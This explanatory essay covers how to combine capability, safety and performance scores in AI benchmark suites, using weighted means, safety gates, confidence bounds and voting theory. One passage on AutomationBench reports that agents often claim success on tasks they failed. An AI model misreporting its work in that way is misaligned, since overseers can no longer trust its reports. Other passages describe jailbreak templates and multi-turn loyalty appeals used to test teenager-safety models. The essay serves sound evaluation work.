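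A geometric mean chosen to protect safety can let a very slow system offset a large loss of safety with a small gain in performance. Suppose a system scores 0.80 on both capability and safety, but only 0.02 on performance because it is so slow and expensive. If its developer raises performance to 0.03, the product of the three scores grows by half, so safety could fall from 0.80 to about 0.53 without reducing the geometric mean. Under the arithmetic mean, the same gain would offset a fall in safety of only 0.01.

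Ravallion suggests that the index's lower limit for income was too high. Similarly, a suite's designer can set the bottom of the performance scale well below any system that people would use. Calculating the exchange rates for the weakest system in the ranking is also worthwhile, because they are likely to be most extreme there.

Rodríguez rejected this reading of the index, arguing that it measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and puts no value on a life. He attributed the large differences in the exchange rate to extra income adding little to capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP had changed the formula because of its trade-offs and so could hardly call them irrelevant. Ravallion's argument is stronger for a benchmark suite, because a buyer who chooses the top-ranked system accepts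 the formula's trade-offs, whatever the designer meant them to express.

The overall scores would not have revealed the problem. Rodríguez calculated that the new formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average. Ravallion found sizeable falls for countries with low scores, but those falls don't show that a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth 51 cents under the formula. Designers therefore need to calculate the exchange rates as well as compare rankings.

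Ravallion agreed with Rodríguez that the old formula had been dubious, and he proposed replacing the geometric mean with an index devised by Chakravarty. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, while the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings.

Within education, UNDP still uses the arithmetic mean, rather than the geometric mean, to combine the schooling that adults have had with the schooling that children can expect. It lets a high value on one fully offset a low value on the other because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. A suite can likewise use different formulas at different levels. An ordinary average may be fine for two similar coding tests, but it is much harder to justify for two different kinds of harm.

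### Failures inside the safety score

All four formulas start from a single safety score, which is usually an average itself. Suppose safety has a third of the total weight and its score averages ten kinds of harm equally. If a system's score on one kind of harm falls from perfect to zero, its total under the arithmetic mean drops by only 3.3 points out of 100.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how much such an average can hide. It is a revised version of the study cited earlier for its contrasting figures on misinformation and privacy. It tested 20 models, all now old, on ten kinds of harm, and the average score was 73.2%. Claude Haiku 3.5 came first with 86.2% but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, giving unsafe replies to 12 of 22 prompts. No other model did better on those prompts. A company that needed a model to protect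 people's privacy could not have told from the average that all 20 were unsuitable.

The average also hid differences between models that looked equally safe. Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 86.0%, 0.2 points behind the top model, but its worst score was 31.8%. Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models' averages, so the ranking of the top models means little.

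A different formula would not have helped much. For the average scores on the ten kinds of harm, the arithmetic mean is 73.2%, the geometric mean is 68.9% and the distance formula gives 66.1%. None of these would lead a reader to suspect that one of the ten scores was 24.3%. With so many components, readers can reliably learn of a very low score only if the report prints it.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide failures on one kind of prompt. The researchers tested 13 open models on 715 prompts in which a Chinese teenager asks for help. GPT-5.5 drafted the prompts, and the researchers checked them and revised or replaced the unsuitable ones. Each reply got a score from −2, for clearly making a danger worse, to +2, for being safe and helpful. InternLM2.5-20B had the best average, but it got negative scores on 12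 of 15 prompts about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. All 13 models got negative scores on at least nine of the 15.

Those 15 prompts about meetings make up about 2% of the test. If a model went from the worst possible score to the best on all of them, its average would rise by only 0.08 on a scale four points wide. Splitting the results into the study's ten broad areas would have revealed only part of the failure. In offline safety, the area that includes these prompts, 51% of replies got negative scores, compared with 79% for the meeting prompts alone.

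The scale itself also lets good replies offset dangerous ones. A reply that clearly makes a danger worse and one that is safe and helpful average to zero, the same score as a harmless but unhelpful reply. A model that alternates between excellent and dangerous advice could therefore get the same average as one that is just useless. The study also reports the share of negative scores, so it doesn't rely on the average alone.

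Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 100 conversations of four turns each. GLM-4-32B, which had ranked sixth on the single prompts, ranked first on the conversations. Yet it got negative scores on six of the ten conversations in which the user built up a relationship with the model and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. Averaging the two parts of the test would have hidden the weaknesses of both GLM-4-32B and the model that led on the single prompts.

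The true failure rates are probably somewhat lower. A person rescored 150 of the results and disagreed with the automatic judge on 40, and the judge had been harsher in 38 of those. The prompts are also invented, so they can't show how often teenagers receive such advice. Even so, 12 negative scores out of 15 would be a serious weakness in a model for schools, and the overall ranking doesn't show it.

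Giving graver harms more weight within the safety score only partly solves the problem. Suppose a test has 95 ordinary prompts and five very serious ones, each counting ten times as much. A model that helps with one serious request and handles everything else perfectly scores 93.1%, the same as a model that fails only ten ordinary prompts. Lonkar accepts such weights for ranking and monitoring, but warns that many correct answers on minor items can dilute one critical error, and asks for a separate error rate for the critical items.

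Designers should therefore publish the score for each kind of harm and show the lowest next to the average. They shouldn't divide the results too finely, though, because some small groups of prompts will look bad by chance. Suppose a model handles 90% of prompts safely whatever the subject, and a tester sorts 750 prompts into 50 groups of 15. There is about a 94% chance that at least one group will have four or more failures, for a score of 73% or lower. Twelve failures in one group would almost never happen by chance. Designers can avoid most false alarms by naming the most serious harms before testing, giving each a few hundred prompts, and repeating any surprisingly low result with new prompts.

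## Minimum standards that weights cannot override

No weighted average guarantees that the top-ranked system is acceptable on every axis. A designer who wants that guarantee can first reject every system that fails any minimum standard, called a gate, and then rank the rest.

Lonkar writes the first step as a multiplication. A system gets 1 for each gate it passes and 0 for each gate it misses, and

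eligible = gate 1 × gate 2 × gate 3 × …

so a single miss makes the result 0. A system passes a gate if

upper bound on its failure rate ≤ highest failure rate allowed.

The upper bound is the measured failure rate plus an allowance for chance. Lonkar also requires a minimum total score. The designer can then rank the eligible systems with any formula.

Systems A, B and C scored 0.50, 0.78 and 0.95 on safety. If the scores are taken as exact, the safety gate determines the winner:

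| Safety gate | Systems left | Winner on capability and performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or lower | A, B, C | A |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.78 | B, C | B |
| Above 0.78, up to 0.95 | C | C |
| Above 0.95 | None | None |

A minimum safety score of 0.75 removes A, which led under the ordinary average. B then beats C on both capability (0.80 against 0.66) and performance (0.70 against 0.62), so B wins whatever weights those two axes have. Raising the minimum to 0.80 also removes B, leaving only C.

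A benchmark suite can set a pass-or-fail limit on any axis. For search systems, Santhanam and colleagues suggested capping delay or cost and ranking by accuracy, setting a minimum accuracy and ranking by delay or cost, or applying several limits before weighting. The limits can also differ by use, since a phone and a data centre have very different resources.

### Gates on single tasks

Some benchmarks apply a gate to each task. AutomationBench-AA, one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, gives agents 657 office tasks in 40 simulated applications such as Gmail and Salesforce. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), the automation company Zapier wrote nearly 12,000 checks on the results. Each check is either an objective the agent must achieve or a guardrail, a condition that holds at the start and must not be broken. For example, a task might be to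 email every customer with an overdue invoice, with a guardrail against emailing those who have paid. An agent that breaks a guardrail gets no credit for that task.

When the benchmark launched in July, Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 48.6%. It had completed 73% of the objectives, so about a third of its completed work earned no credit. According to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page, the current leader, Gemini 4 Neon, scores 79.3% and completes about 94% of objectives. It therefore loses credit for about a sixth of its completed work.

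Zapier's own *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is stricter. It gives credit only if a task passes every check, and uses partial credit only for diagnosis. Both versions inspect the final state of the applications, which is wise because agents often wrongly report success. In one analysis, this happened in 72% of failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by Gemini.

FrontierCode divides its criteria into blockers, which code must pass for a project's maintainer to accept it, and lesser criteria such as readability. Code that fails any blocker scores zero, and code that passes them all gets a weighted score (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Version 2.0 keeps the zero for failing a blocker.

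One of their examples shows how much a result can depend on what the designer treats as a blocker. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was the same either way, but a later change to the function could have split the warnings, so the maintainer had made this a blocker. To catch blockers that are too strict, the task writers also try to write a good alternative solution and see whether the grading wrongly rejects it. Designers of safety gates could similarly check whether their gates reject harmless replies.

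There is some evidence that experts let one serious error outweigh otherwise good work. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models understand air traffic controllers' instructions, weighting each piece of information according to aviation standards and the ratings of 40 controllers. When a model changed an altitude from flight level 240 to 250, a weighted average still gave the output a score of 0.68, while a weighted geometric mean gave it 0.02. Across 200 outputs, the geometric mean correlated better with controllers' ratings of acceptability (0.68, against 0.59 for the average). The advantage is modest and comes from one profession, but it supports treating some errors as disqualifying.

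A gate on each task doesn't set a minimum standard for the whole system, because the benchmark still averages the task scores. Suppose agent X breaks a guardrail on 10 of 100 tasks and does the other 90 perfectly, while agent Y never breaks one but completes only 85% of its objectives. X scores 90 and Y scores 85, so X ranks first. If a buyer can accept violations on at most 2% of tasks, the suite needs a second gate that excludes any agent above that limit, including X.

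Each safety gate needs to be paired with a gate on useful work, such as a minimum share of harmless requests answered, because a model can pass a safety gate by doing very little. Two old, small Gemma 3 models average 0.00 violations per task on AutomationBench-AA, probably because they accomplish too little to break anything. A gate on refusals has the same weakness as a gate on violations.

### Gates on a whole system

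MLPerf Inference, the MLCommons benchmark for the speed of AI hardware and software, sets minimum standards, and missing one can invalidate a whole result. In its closed division, where competitors run equivalent models, a system running Llama 3.1 405B must reach 99% of the accuracy of a 16-bit reference version, according to MLCommons. This rule prevents a company from winning by compressing the model until it is fast but inaccurate.

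The test that imitates a live service also limits the delay. Under MLCommons's instructions, a run is invalid if the tester sets a request rate too high for the system to meet the limit. The highest valid rate is usually around 80% of the system's rate with no limit on delay, and on some systems it is below 50%. A buyer who looked only at the unrestricted figure could therefore overestimate the useful speed by a factor of two. MLCommons (2026) has since added a test of DeepSeek-R1 with a tight limit on delay, for interactive use.

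These gates cover capability and performance but not safety. A similar accuracy gate could easily pass the compressed models in Kadadekar's study that kept their quality but refused fewer harmful requests, so a suite that scores all three needs a separate safety gate.

In the Model Trust Scores from Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, buyers first screen models for "non-negotiables", such as data security, availability on their cloud service and legal permission to use the model, and then weigh capability, safety, cost and speed. Credo AI rules out DeepSeek's own R1 service for many businesses because the service's terms let DeepSeek train on customers' data. A company can avoid those terms by running R1 on its own machines, so minimum standards have to apply to each deployment of a model rather than to the model in general.

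Credo AI's approach leaves safety scores in the second step, where a model's speed and low price can still make up for poor safety. A buyer who considers some safety failures unacceptable should check for them in the first step.

### Why passing scores need a margin

A measured score depends partly on which prompts the tester happens to choose. If a system would handle 73% of all relevant prompts correctly and is tested on a random 500, it has about a 17% chance of passing a minimum standard of 75% that its true accuracy doesn't meet.

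To reduce that risk, a tester can compare the gate with a lower confidence bound. The one-sided 95% lower bound is a figure that a tester calculates so that, over many tests, it exceeds the true rate only about 5% of the time. For reasonably large tests,

lower bound ≈ score − 1.645 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of prompts).

Suppose B's safety score of 0.78 is the share of independent prompts that it handled correctly. With 500 prompts, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is 0.78 − 1.645 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500), or about 0.7495, so B narrowly misses a gate of 0.75. With 1,000 prompts, the same score would pass.

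| Prompts | B's lower bound | Result at a gate of 0.75 | Chance of passing for a system whose true rate is 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7495 | Misses | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.758 | Passes | 74% |
| 2,000 | 0.765 | Passes | 94% |

With 500 prompts, C would win by default, although the test hasn't shown that B is unacceptable. B's upper bound is about 0.81, so its true rate could easily be above the gate. A suite should therefore have three results: pass, fail and undecided. B would be undecided, and its developer could ask for a larger test on new prompts. The tester has to fix the size of that test in advance, because adding prompts until a system passes raises the chance of admitting an unacceptable one.

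### Proving that failures are rare

For serious harms, the gate may allow only one failure in 1,000 requests. A model that has no failures in a test may still have a failure rate above zero, and Lonkar gives the formula for what the result implies about that rate.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a clean result to have at most a 5% chance when p is at the limit:

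(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A handy approximation is that n trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3 ÷ n.

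Passing such a gate with zero failures takes the fewest trials, but it is a strict test. A system that fails once in 3,000 requests has a third of the failure rate that a gate of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A designer can allow one failure by raising the number of trials to 4,742.

The same reasoning applies to existing thresholds. AILuminate's top grade allows 12 violations, but a system with exactly 12 could well have a true violation rate above the 0.1% limit. If MLCommons required 95% confidence that the true rate was within the limit, it could allow only six violations.

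An automatic judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 500 would give a perfect system about six false failures in 2,995 trials. People should check every reply that decides whether a system passes. They should also check a sample of the replies the judge marked safe, because missed failures make a system look better than it is.

### Related prompts, several gates and second attempts

The sample sizes assume independent trials, but safety prompts often come in families. Suppose a tester puts each of 300 harmful requests into ten jailbreak templates to make 3,000 prompts. If a system always treats all ten versions of a request alike, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and a clean result rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. In less extreme cases, a standard correction is

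effective trials ≈ prompts ÷ (1 + (family size − 1) × correlation within families).

With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 prompts count as about 1,070 independent ones, so seeing no failures rules out failure rates above about 1 in 360. Repeating prompts has a similar effect, so running 600 prompts five times each does not give 3,000 independent trials. The remedy is to write a larger number of distinct requests.

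If a suite has ten gates and publishes an independent bound for each at 95% confidence, there is about a 40% chance that at least one bound is wrong. Lonkar recommends dividing the permitted error among the gates if all the bounds have to hold together. With ten gates, each bound would need 99.5% confidence, which raises the number of clean trials needed per gate to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to 5,296.

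That correction isn't necessary if the only aim is to limit the chance of admitting an unacceptable system. A system that is unacceptable on one gate must pass that gate by chance to be admitted, which has a probability of at most 5% however many other gates there are. Extra gates mainly increase the chance of rejecting good systems. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent gates has only a 35% chance of passing them all, so designers should reserve gates for disqualifying failures.

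Repeated attempts make any minimum standard easier to pass by chance. A system right at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. MLPerf (2019) warned competitors in its early rules against submitting only their best runs. A suite should limit the number of attempts, publish all of them, and use new prompts each time.

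### Cliffs and arbitrary levels

A fair objection to gates is that they can give nearly identical systems opposite results. If one system's bound is 0.751 and another's is 0.749, a gate of 0.75 admits the first and rejects the second, although no user would notice the difference.

The decision to launch a system is often all or nothing, but where a middle course exists, the suite can use several levels. Lonkar proposes four: research only, use with a person checking the critical results, automation of low-risk cases, and full automation within a defined scope. A system that narrowly misses the standard for full automation can still do useful work at a lower level. Publishing the bound next to the result also lets readers see how close each system came.

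The level can also look arbitrary. MLPerf's early rules describe its 99% confidence level as "somewhat arbitrarily selected", and nothing in the scores of A, B and C makes 0.75 a better gate than 0.80. Weights can look arbitrary too, but a gate is easier to discuss because people can understand "no more than one dangerous reply in 1,000" without knowing the scoring formula. The designer should also publish the winner at other levels, as in the first table above. B wins there at any gate from just above 0.50 to 0.78, so a reader who prefers 0.70 to 0.75 would get the same winner.

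### Doing just enough to pass

If safety counts only toward passing the minimum standard, a developer has no reason to improve it once the system passes, and may even sacrifice some safety for speed. A system with a safety score of 0.99 would get no more credit for safety than one that passes with 0.79.

The confidence bound discourages developers from aiming exactly at the minimum. With 1,000 prompts and a gate of 0.75, a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true rate of about 0.79. The designer can also count safety in the ranking as well as in the gate. With equal weights on all three axes, B still beats C, by 0.760 to 0.743, but C now gets credit for its better safety. Strengths on the other axes can offset some of that advantage, but only among systems that have met the minimum.

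Developers might also train on the gate's test, which is one more reason to keep its prompts private and change them.

### When no system passes

A strict set of gates can reject everything. If a buyer required a safety score of 0.80 and a capability score of 0.70, A and B would fail on safety and C on capability. This happens with real systems too. Singapore AISI (2026), a government-backed AI safety institute, reports a test of three agents for leaks of private data in ordinary work. None was fully correct and fully safe in all scenarios, and agents often completed a task but looked at information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person. Every model in the first AutomationBench-AA results broke guardrails, and the lowest average was 0.46 violations per task.

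If no system passes, a ranking can still show the separate scores, but without a winner. Lonkar insists that nobody relax a limit after seeing the test errors, since a limit protects no one if it is relaxed whenever systems fail. The buyer can instead change the system or its job, for example by adding a filter, removing an agent's ability to send emails, or having a person approve its work. The new configuration then needs its own test.

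Sometimes the gate is too strict. If a company's current staff make the same error twice as often as the gate allows, rejecting every AI system may leave customers worse off. The company can then set a new level for the next round, publish its reasons, and test on new prompts.

### Setting the level from tolerable harm

A designer can work backwards from the amount of harm that people are prepared to accept:

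highest failure rate = tolerable incidents per year ÷ (risky requests per year × chance that a failure causes an incident).

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's assistant gets 20,000 questions a year about medicines that are dangerous together. The company estimates that one dangerous answer in 100 would lead to a serious injury. A panel that includes patients decides that the assistant may be used only if it would cause at most one such injury in five years, or 0.2 a year. The assistant can therefore give dangerous answers to at most 0.2 ÷ (20,000 × 0.01), or 1 in 1,000, of these questions. To show that it meets this limit, it must answer 2,995 independent test questions without a dangerous answer. If the number of questions a year grows tenfold, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000 and the test grows to 29,956 questions.

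The estimates can easily be wrong. If one wrong answer in 20 led to an injury, the original limit would be 1 in 5,000, and the test would need about 15,000 questions. The company should use cautious estimates and replace them with real figures once it has them. For deliberate misuse, it should also count repeated attempts.

For the most serious harms, this calculation can produce a required failure rate too low for any test to confirm. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. A gate on refusing to help with weapons is still a useful check that the safeguards work, but passing it can't establish that the remaining risk is tolerable. The decision to deploy must also depend on other protections, such as restricting who can use the system and which tools it can reach.

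## Checking the ranking and publishing the results

Only systems that pass the gates enter the ranking. Their order depends on the weights, the tests and the formula, which another designer could reasonably have chosen differently. Before publishing, a designer should find out which of these choices determine which system ranks first.

### Varying the weights

The simplest check is a sweep, in which the designer changes one weight in small steps and notes where the winner changes. In the running example, A, B and C score 0.92, 0.80 and 0.66 on capability, 0.50, 0.78 and 0.95 on safety, and 0.90, 0.70 and 0.62 on performance. Suppose that safety has weight w and the other two axes share the rest equally. The average of capability and performance is 0.91 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.64 for C, so under the arithmetic mean the totals are

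A = 0.91 × (1 − w) + 0.50 × w = 0.91 − 0.41w

B = 0.75 × (1 − w) + 0.78 × w = 0.75 + 0.03w

C = 0.64 × (1 − w) + 0.95 × w = 0.64 + 0.31w.

A and B tie when 0.91 − 0.41w = 0.75 + 0.03w, so w = 0.16 ÷ 0.44, or 0.364. B and C tie when w = 0.11 ÷ 0.28, or 0.393. A leads when w is below 0.364, B leads when it is between 0.364 and 0.393, and C leads when it is above 0.393.

With equal weights, safety counts for 0.333 and A wins. At 0.40, C wins, and hardly anyone could explain why safety should count for 0.33 rather than 0.40. The choice therefore depends on how much safety matters, and A's first place means little by itself. Choosing C over A raises the safety score by 45 points but lowers capability by 26 and performance by 28. Most people will find that trade easier to judge than a weight.

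B has the highest total only within a narrow range of safety weights, but for any weight from 0.30 to 0.50 its total is within 0.03 of the leader's. Over the same range, A falls as much as 0.09 behind and C as much as 0.054. A buyer who is unsure which weight in that range to use therefore risks the smallest shortfall by choosing B.

Errors in the scores also move the points where the lead changes. B would overtake A at a safety weight of 0.340 if A's true safety score were 0.47, and at 0.390 if it were 0.53. A designer should therefore not print these points to three decimal places as if they were exact.

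A sweep of one weight keeps the other two equal. To vary all three, a designer can draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each system wins. If every set of weights that adds up to one is equally likely, A wins 58% of the time, C 36% and B 6%. These percentages depend on which weights the designer allows, so 58% is not the chance that A is the best system. If the designer keeps only the draws in which safety has the largest weight, C wins 96% of the time, B 3% and A 1%. A suite that publishes such percentages should therefore also publish the range of weights and the reason for it. One defensible range is the spread of weights that the members of a panel proposed.

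### Leaving out one test at a time

The choice of tests is worth checking in the same way. Suppose each system's safety score is the average of four tests. The table shows the scores on each test and the equally weighted totals without that test.

| Safety test | Scores of A, B, C | Totals of A, B, C without it | Winner without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.80, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.740, 0.747, 0.739 | B |
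| Jailbreaks | 0.20, 0.65, 0.93 | 0.807, 0.774, 0.746 | A |
| Harmless requests | 0.70, 0.85, 0.92 | 0.751, 0.752, 0.747 | B |
| Agent tasks | 0.30, 0.72, 0.96 | 0.796, 0.767, 0.742 | A |

With all four tests, A leads B by 0.773 to 0.760, but it loses that lead if either the plain requests or the harmless requests are removed. The designer should check these two tests first for faulty questions, leaked prompts and mistakes by the judge, because an error in either could change the winner. Their effect on the ranking is not a reason to remove them.

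The table also shows how a gap in the suite could mislead readers. System A resists jailbreaks worst, so a team that had not thought to test for them would have published A's lead over B as 0.032 instead of 0.013.

### What voting theory adds

All these checks are necessary because a weighted total needs exchange rates between the axes. A designer might hope to avoid them by holding a vote across the axes, ranking one system above another if it is better on more of them. Nobody then has to choose a scale or decide how to trade seconds against refusals.

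The vote is a bad idea for the running example. A beats B and C on both capability and performance, so it wins each comparison by two axes to one, and it would still win if its safety score were 0.01. Giving safety more votes hardly helps. As long as each axis has less than half the votes, any two axes outvote the third, so safety has no more influence with 45% of the votes than with 10%. Once safety has more than half, it decides every comparison by itself unless the two systems tie on it.

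Voting can also fail to produce a ranking at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied voting theory to HELM's published results for 23 older models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, three of the models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length of answer in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
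| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore beats one of the others on two of the three metrics and loses to the other, so no ranking can agree with all three pairwise comparisons.

The last vote makes little sense given the sizes of the gaps. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although it is 25 points less accurate. The questions are multiple-choice and each answer is a single letter, so a fraction of a byte makes no difference. A designer who finds a cycle like this should first ask whether every metric should count as a vote.

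Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle. The figure therefore shows that cycles are easy to find, not that most rankings contain one. In a broader test with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65% of the 198,702 cases. The order was always consistent when all three metrics measured accuracy, but only 80.84% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

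The metrics covered accuracy, time, length and closely related measures, but not safety. The results therefore can't show how often capability, safety and performance would produce a cycle, but they suggest that cycles are more likely when the metrics measure different things, as these three axes should.

Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics avoids cycles, but adding a model can still reverse the order of two others, as adding D did under min-max scaling. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition changed the order of the original 15.

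In world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than the other 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem is general. Suppose that a rule uses only the order of the models on each metric and has to work whatever those orders are. With at least two metrics and three models, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

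- It always produces a consistent ranking.
- It ranks one model above another whenever the first is better on every metric.
- No single metric decides every comparison.
- The order of two models depends only on which of them is better on each metric.

Majority voting breaks the first condition because it can produce a cycle, and average ranks break the last because adding a system can reorder the others. A weighted total on fixed scales avoids both problems, since each system gets one number that doesn't depend on the other systems. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only rules that ignore the sizes of the gaps between systems, and a weighted total uses them. Comparing gaps on different axes requires exchange rates, so the designer has to choose weights. Choosing them is hard, but voting theory gives a good reason to do it.

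### When majority voting works

Designers who still prefer majority voting can check whether the metrics' rankings fit any of three patterns that Gordienko and colleagues describe. If they do, voting gives a consistent order, and adding a model can't reverse the order of two others as long as the pattern still holds.

- Single-peaked rankings. All the models fit on one line so that each metric has a favourite point on it, and models rank lower on that metric the further they are from that point in either direction.
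- Group-separable rankings. In any set of three or more models, every metric places the same group entirely above, or entirely below, the rest. The metrics can disagree about which of the two it is.
- Near agreement. Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns guarantee a consistent order only if the number of metrics is odd and at least three.

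The questions on human ageing illustrate the first pattern. A later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. All three metrics fit a line that runs from the later GPT-4 through the earlier one to GPT-3.5. The earlier GPT-4 beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics, so a team that needed a compromise could sensibly choose it.

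A, B and C fit on a line in the same way, in alphabetical order. The vote among them is perfectly consistent but still produces a bad ranking, because the winning system has a safety score of 0.50.

If none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing the majority vote directly, then looking for a model that beats every other one. If no model does, the suite can publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets, comparing seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy and on the time they took to train and run. Only four datasets fitted one of the patterns, but 40 gave a full ranking. Another 21 had an overall winner but no full ranking, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that excluded at least one method.

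They also checked how easily the MMLU results could change. Where majority voting on accuracy, time and length gave a consistent order, they resampled the questions thousands of times. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole order stayed the same in only 75.6%. Designers using a weighted total can run the same check, and first place will probably be more stable than the rest of the ranking.

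### How many tests a developer would have to rig

Developers can also change a ranking on purpose by training a model on the test questions. In May 2026, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculated the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. The calculation covered 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. For the typical model, the numbers were as follows:

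| Formula | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority vote across tests | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An average is easy to rig because a large gain on a few tests raises it as much as small gains on many. Suppose a model trails the leader by 4 points on the average of ten tests. It needs 40 more points in total to catch up, and training on one test where it scored 55 could add up to 45. Under a win rate, the same gain helps only to the extent that the model overtakes rivals on that test.

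The calculation assumes that training on a test produces a perfect score and never harms the other results, which makes rigging look easier than it is. The figures also describe typical models, most of which are far from first place. Win rates offer less of an advantage among models close to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would put about 44 of the 4,507 models first under an average score, 22 under a win rate and 15 under a majority vote.

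Resistance to rigging is therefore a weak reason to adopt win rates, which depend on the other models in the table and don't reflect how badly a system fails. HELM used win rates at first, but its new capability ranking in 2025 used average scores, partly because small differences in scores could change win rates too much.

In a three-axis suite, the danger is greatest on the axis with the fewest tests. With four safety tests and equal weights for the axes, each safety test has a weight of one twelfth. B trails A by 0.0133, so it could take first place by raising its jailbreak score from 0.65 to just over 0.81. If there were ten capability tests, B would need to gain more than 0.40 on one of them. Keeping prompts private and replacing them regularly therefore matters most for the tests with the most weight.

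Testers should measure speed through ordinary customer accounts, because a provider that recognised a tester's account could give that account's requests priority. Training a model on the test questions, however, would not make it faster.

### What a Pareto front can narrow down

Drawing the Pareto front avoids the need for weights. It drops a system only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the running example, it removes D but leaves the choice between A, B and C open.

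A Pareto front rules out fewer systems as the number of axes grows. If scores on different axes were unrelated, about three of ten systems would be on the front with two axes, and about five with three. If 14 tests were treated as 14 separate axes, all ten systems would nearly always be on it. The front therefore works best when the tests for each axis are combined into one score, although each of those scores already depends on how its tests are weighted.

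The front can still include good systems that no weighted average would rank first. Suppose that B's safety score were 0.70 instead of 0.78. B would stay on the front, but either A or C would have a higher total under any set of weights. A sweep that lists only winners would therefore omit B, even though it would be the only one of the three with no score below 0.70.

Small errors can move a system on or off the front, so a chart should show the margin of error around each point. Designers should count a system as beaten only if the differences are larger than chance could easily explain. They should also use a program to compute the front from the full table, since even the paper that introduced CLEAR marked the wrong agents.

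### A results table

A suite should publish the scores for all three axes next to any total, along with the worst result within each axis. The table shows how this might look for A, B and C, assuming 500 prompts in each safety test. The figures after the ± signs are 95% margins of error.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.66 ± 0.02 |
| Worst capability test | 0.85, long documents | 0.71, coding | 0.48, coding |
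| Safety | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| Worst safety test | 0.20, jailbreaks | 0.65, jailbreaks | 0.92, harmless requests |
| Performance | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Worst performance measure | 0.84, cost | 0.62, completion time | 0.55, cost |
| Total, equal weights | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.743 |
| Leads when safety's weight is | Below 0.364 | 0.364 to 0.393 | Above 0.393 |

A leads B by only 0.013, and the margin of error on that lead would be about 0.013 even if the performance scores were exact. Printing only "1. A, 2. B, 3. C" would make this near tie look like a clear win. The table also shows that A resists only a fifth of jailbreaks, which a buyer should know before looking at any total.

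The weights, the end points of the scales and the full configuration should appear on the same page as the table. A downloadable file should give the raw results, including refusal rates, seconds and dollars, because someone planning a budget can't use a performance score of 0.70. If the suite has gates, the table should mark the systems that failed them and leave their totals blank.

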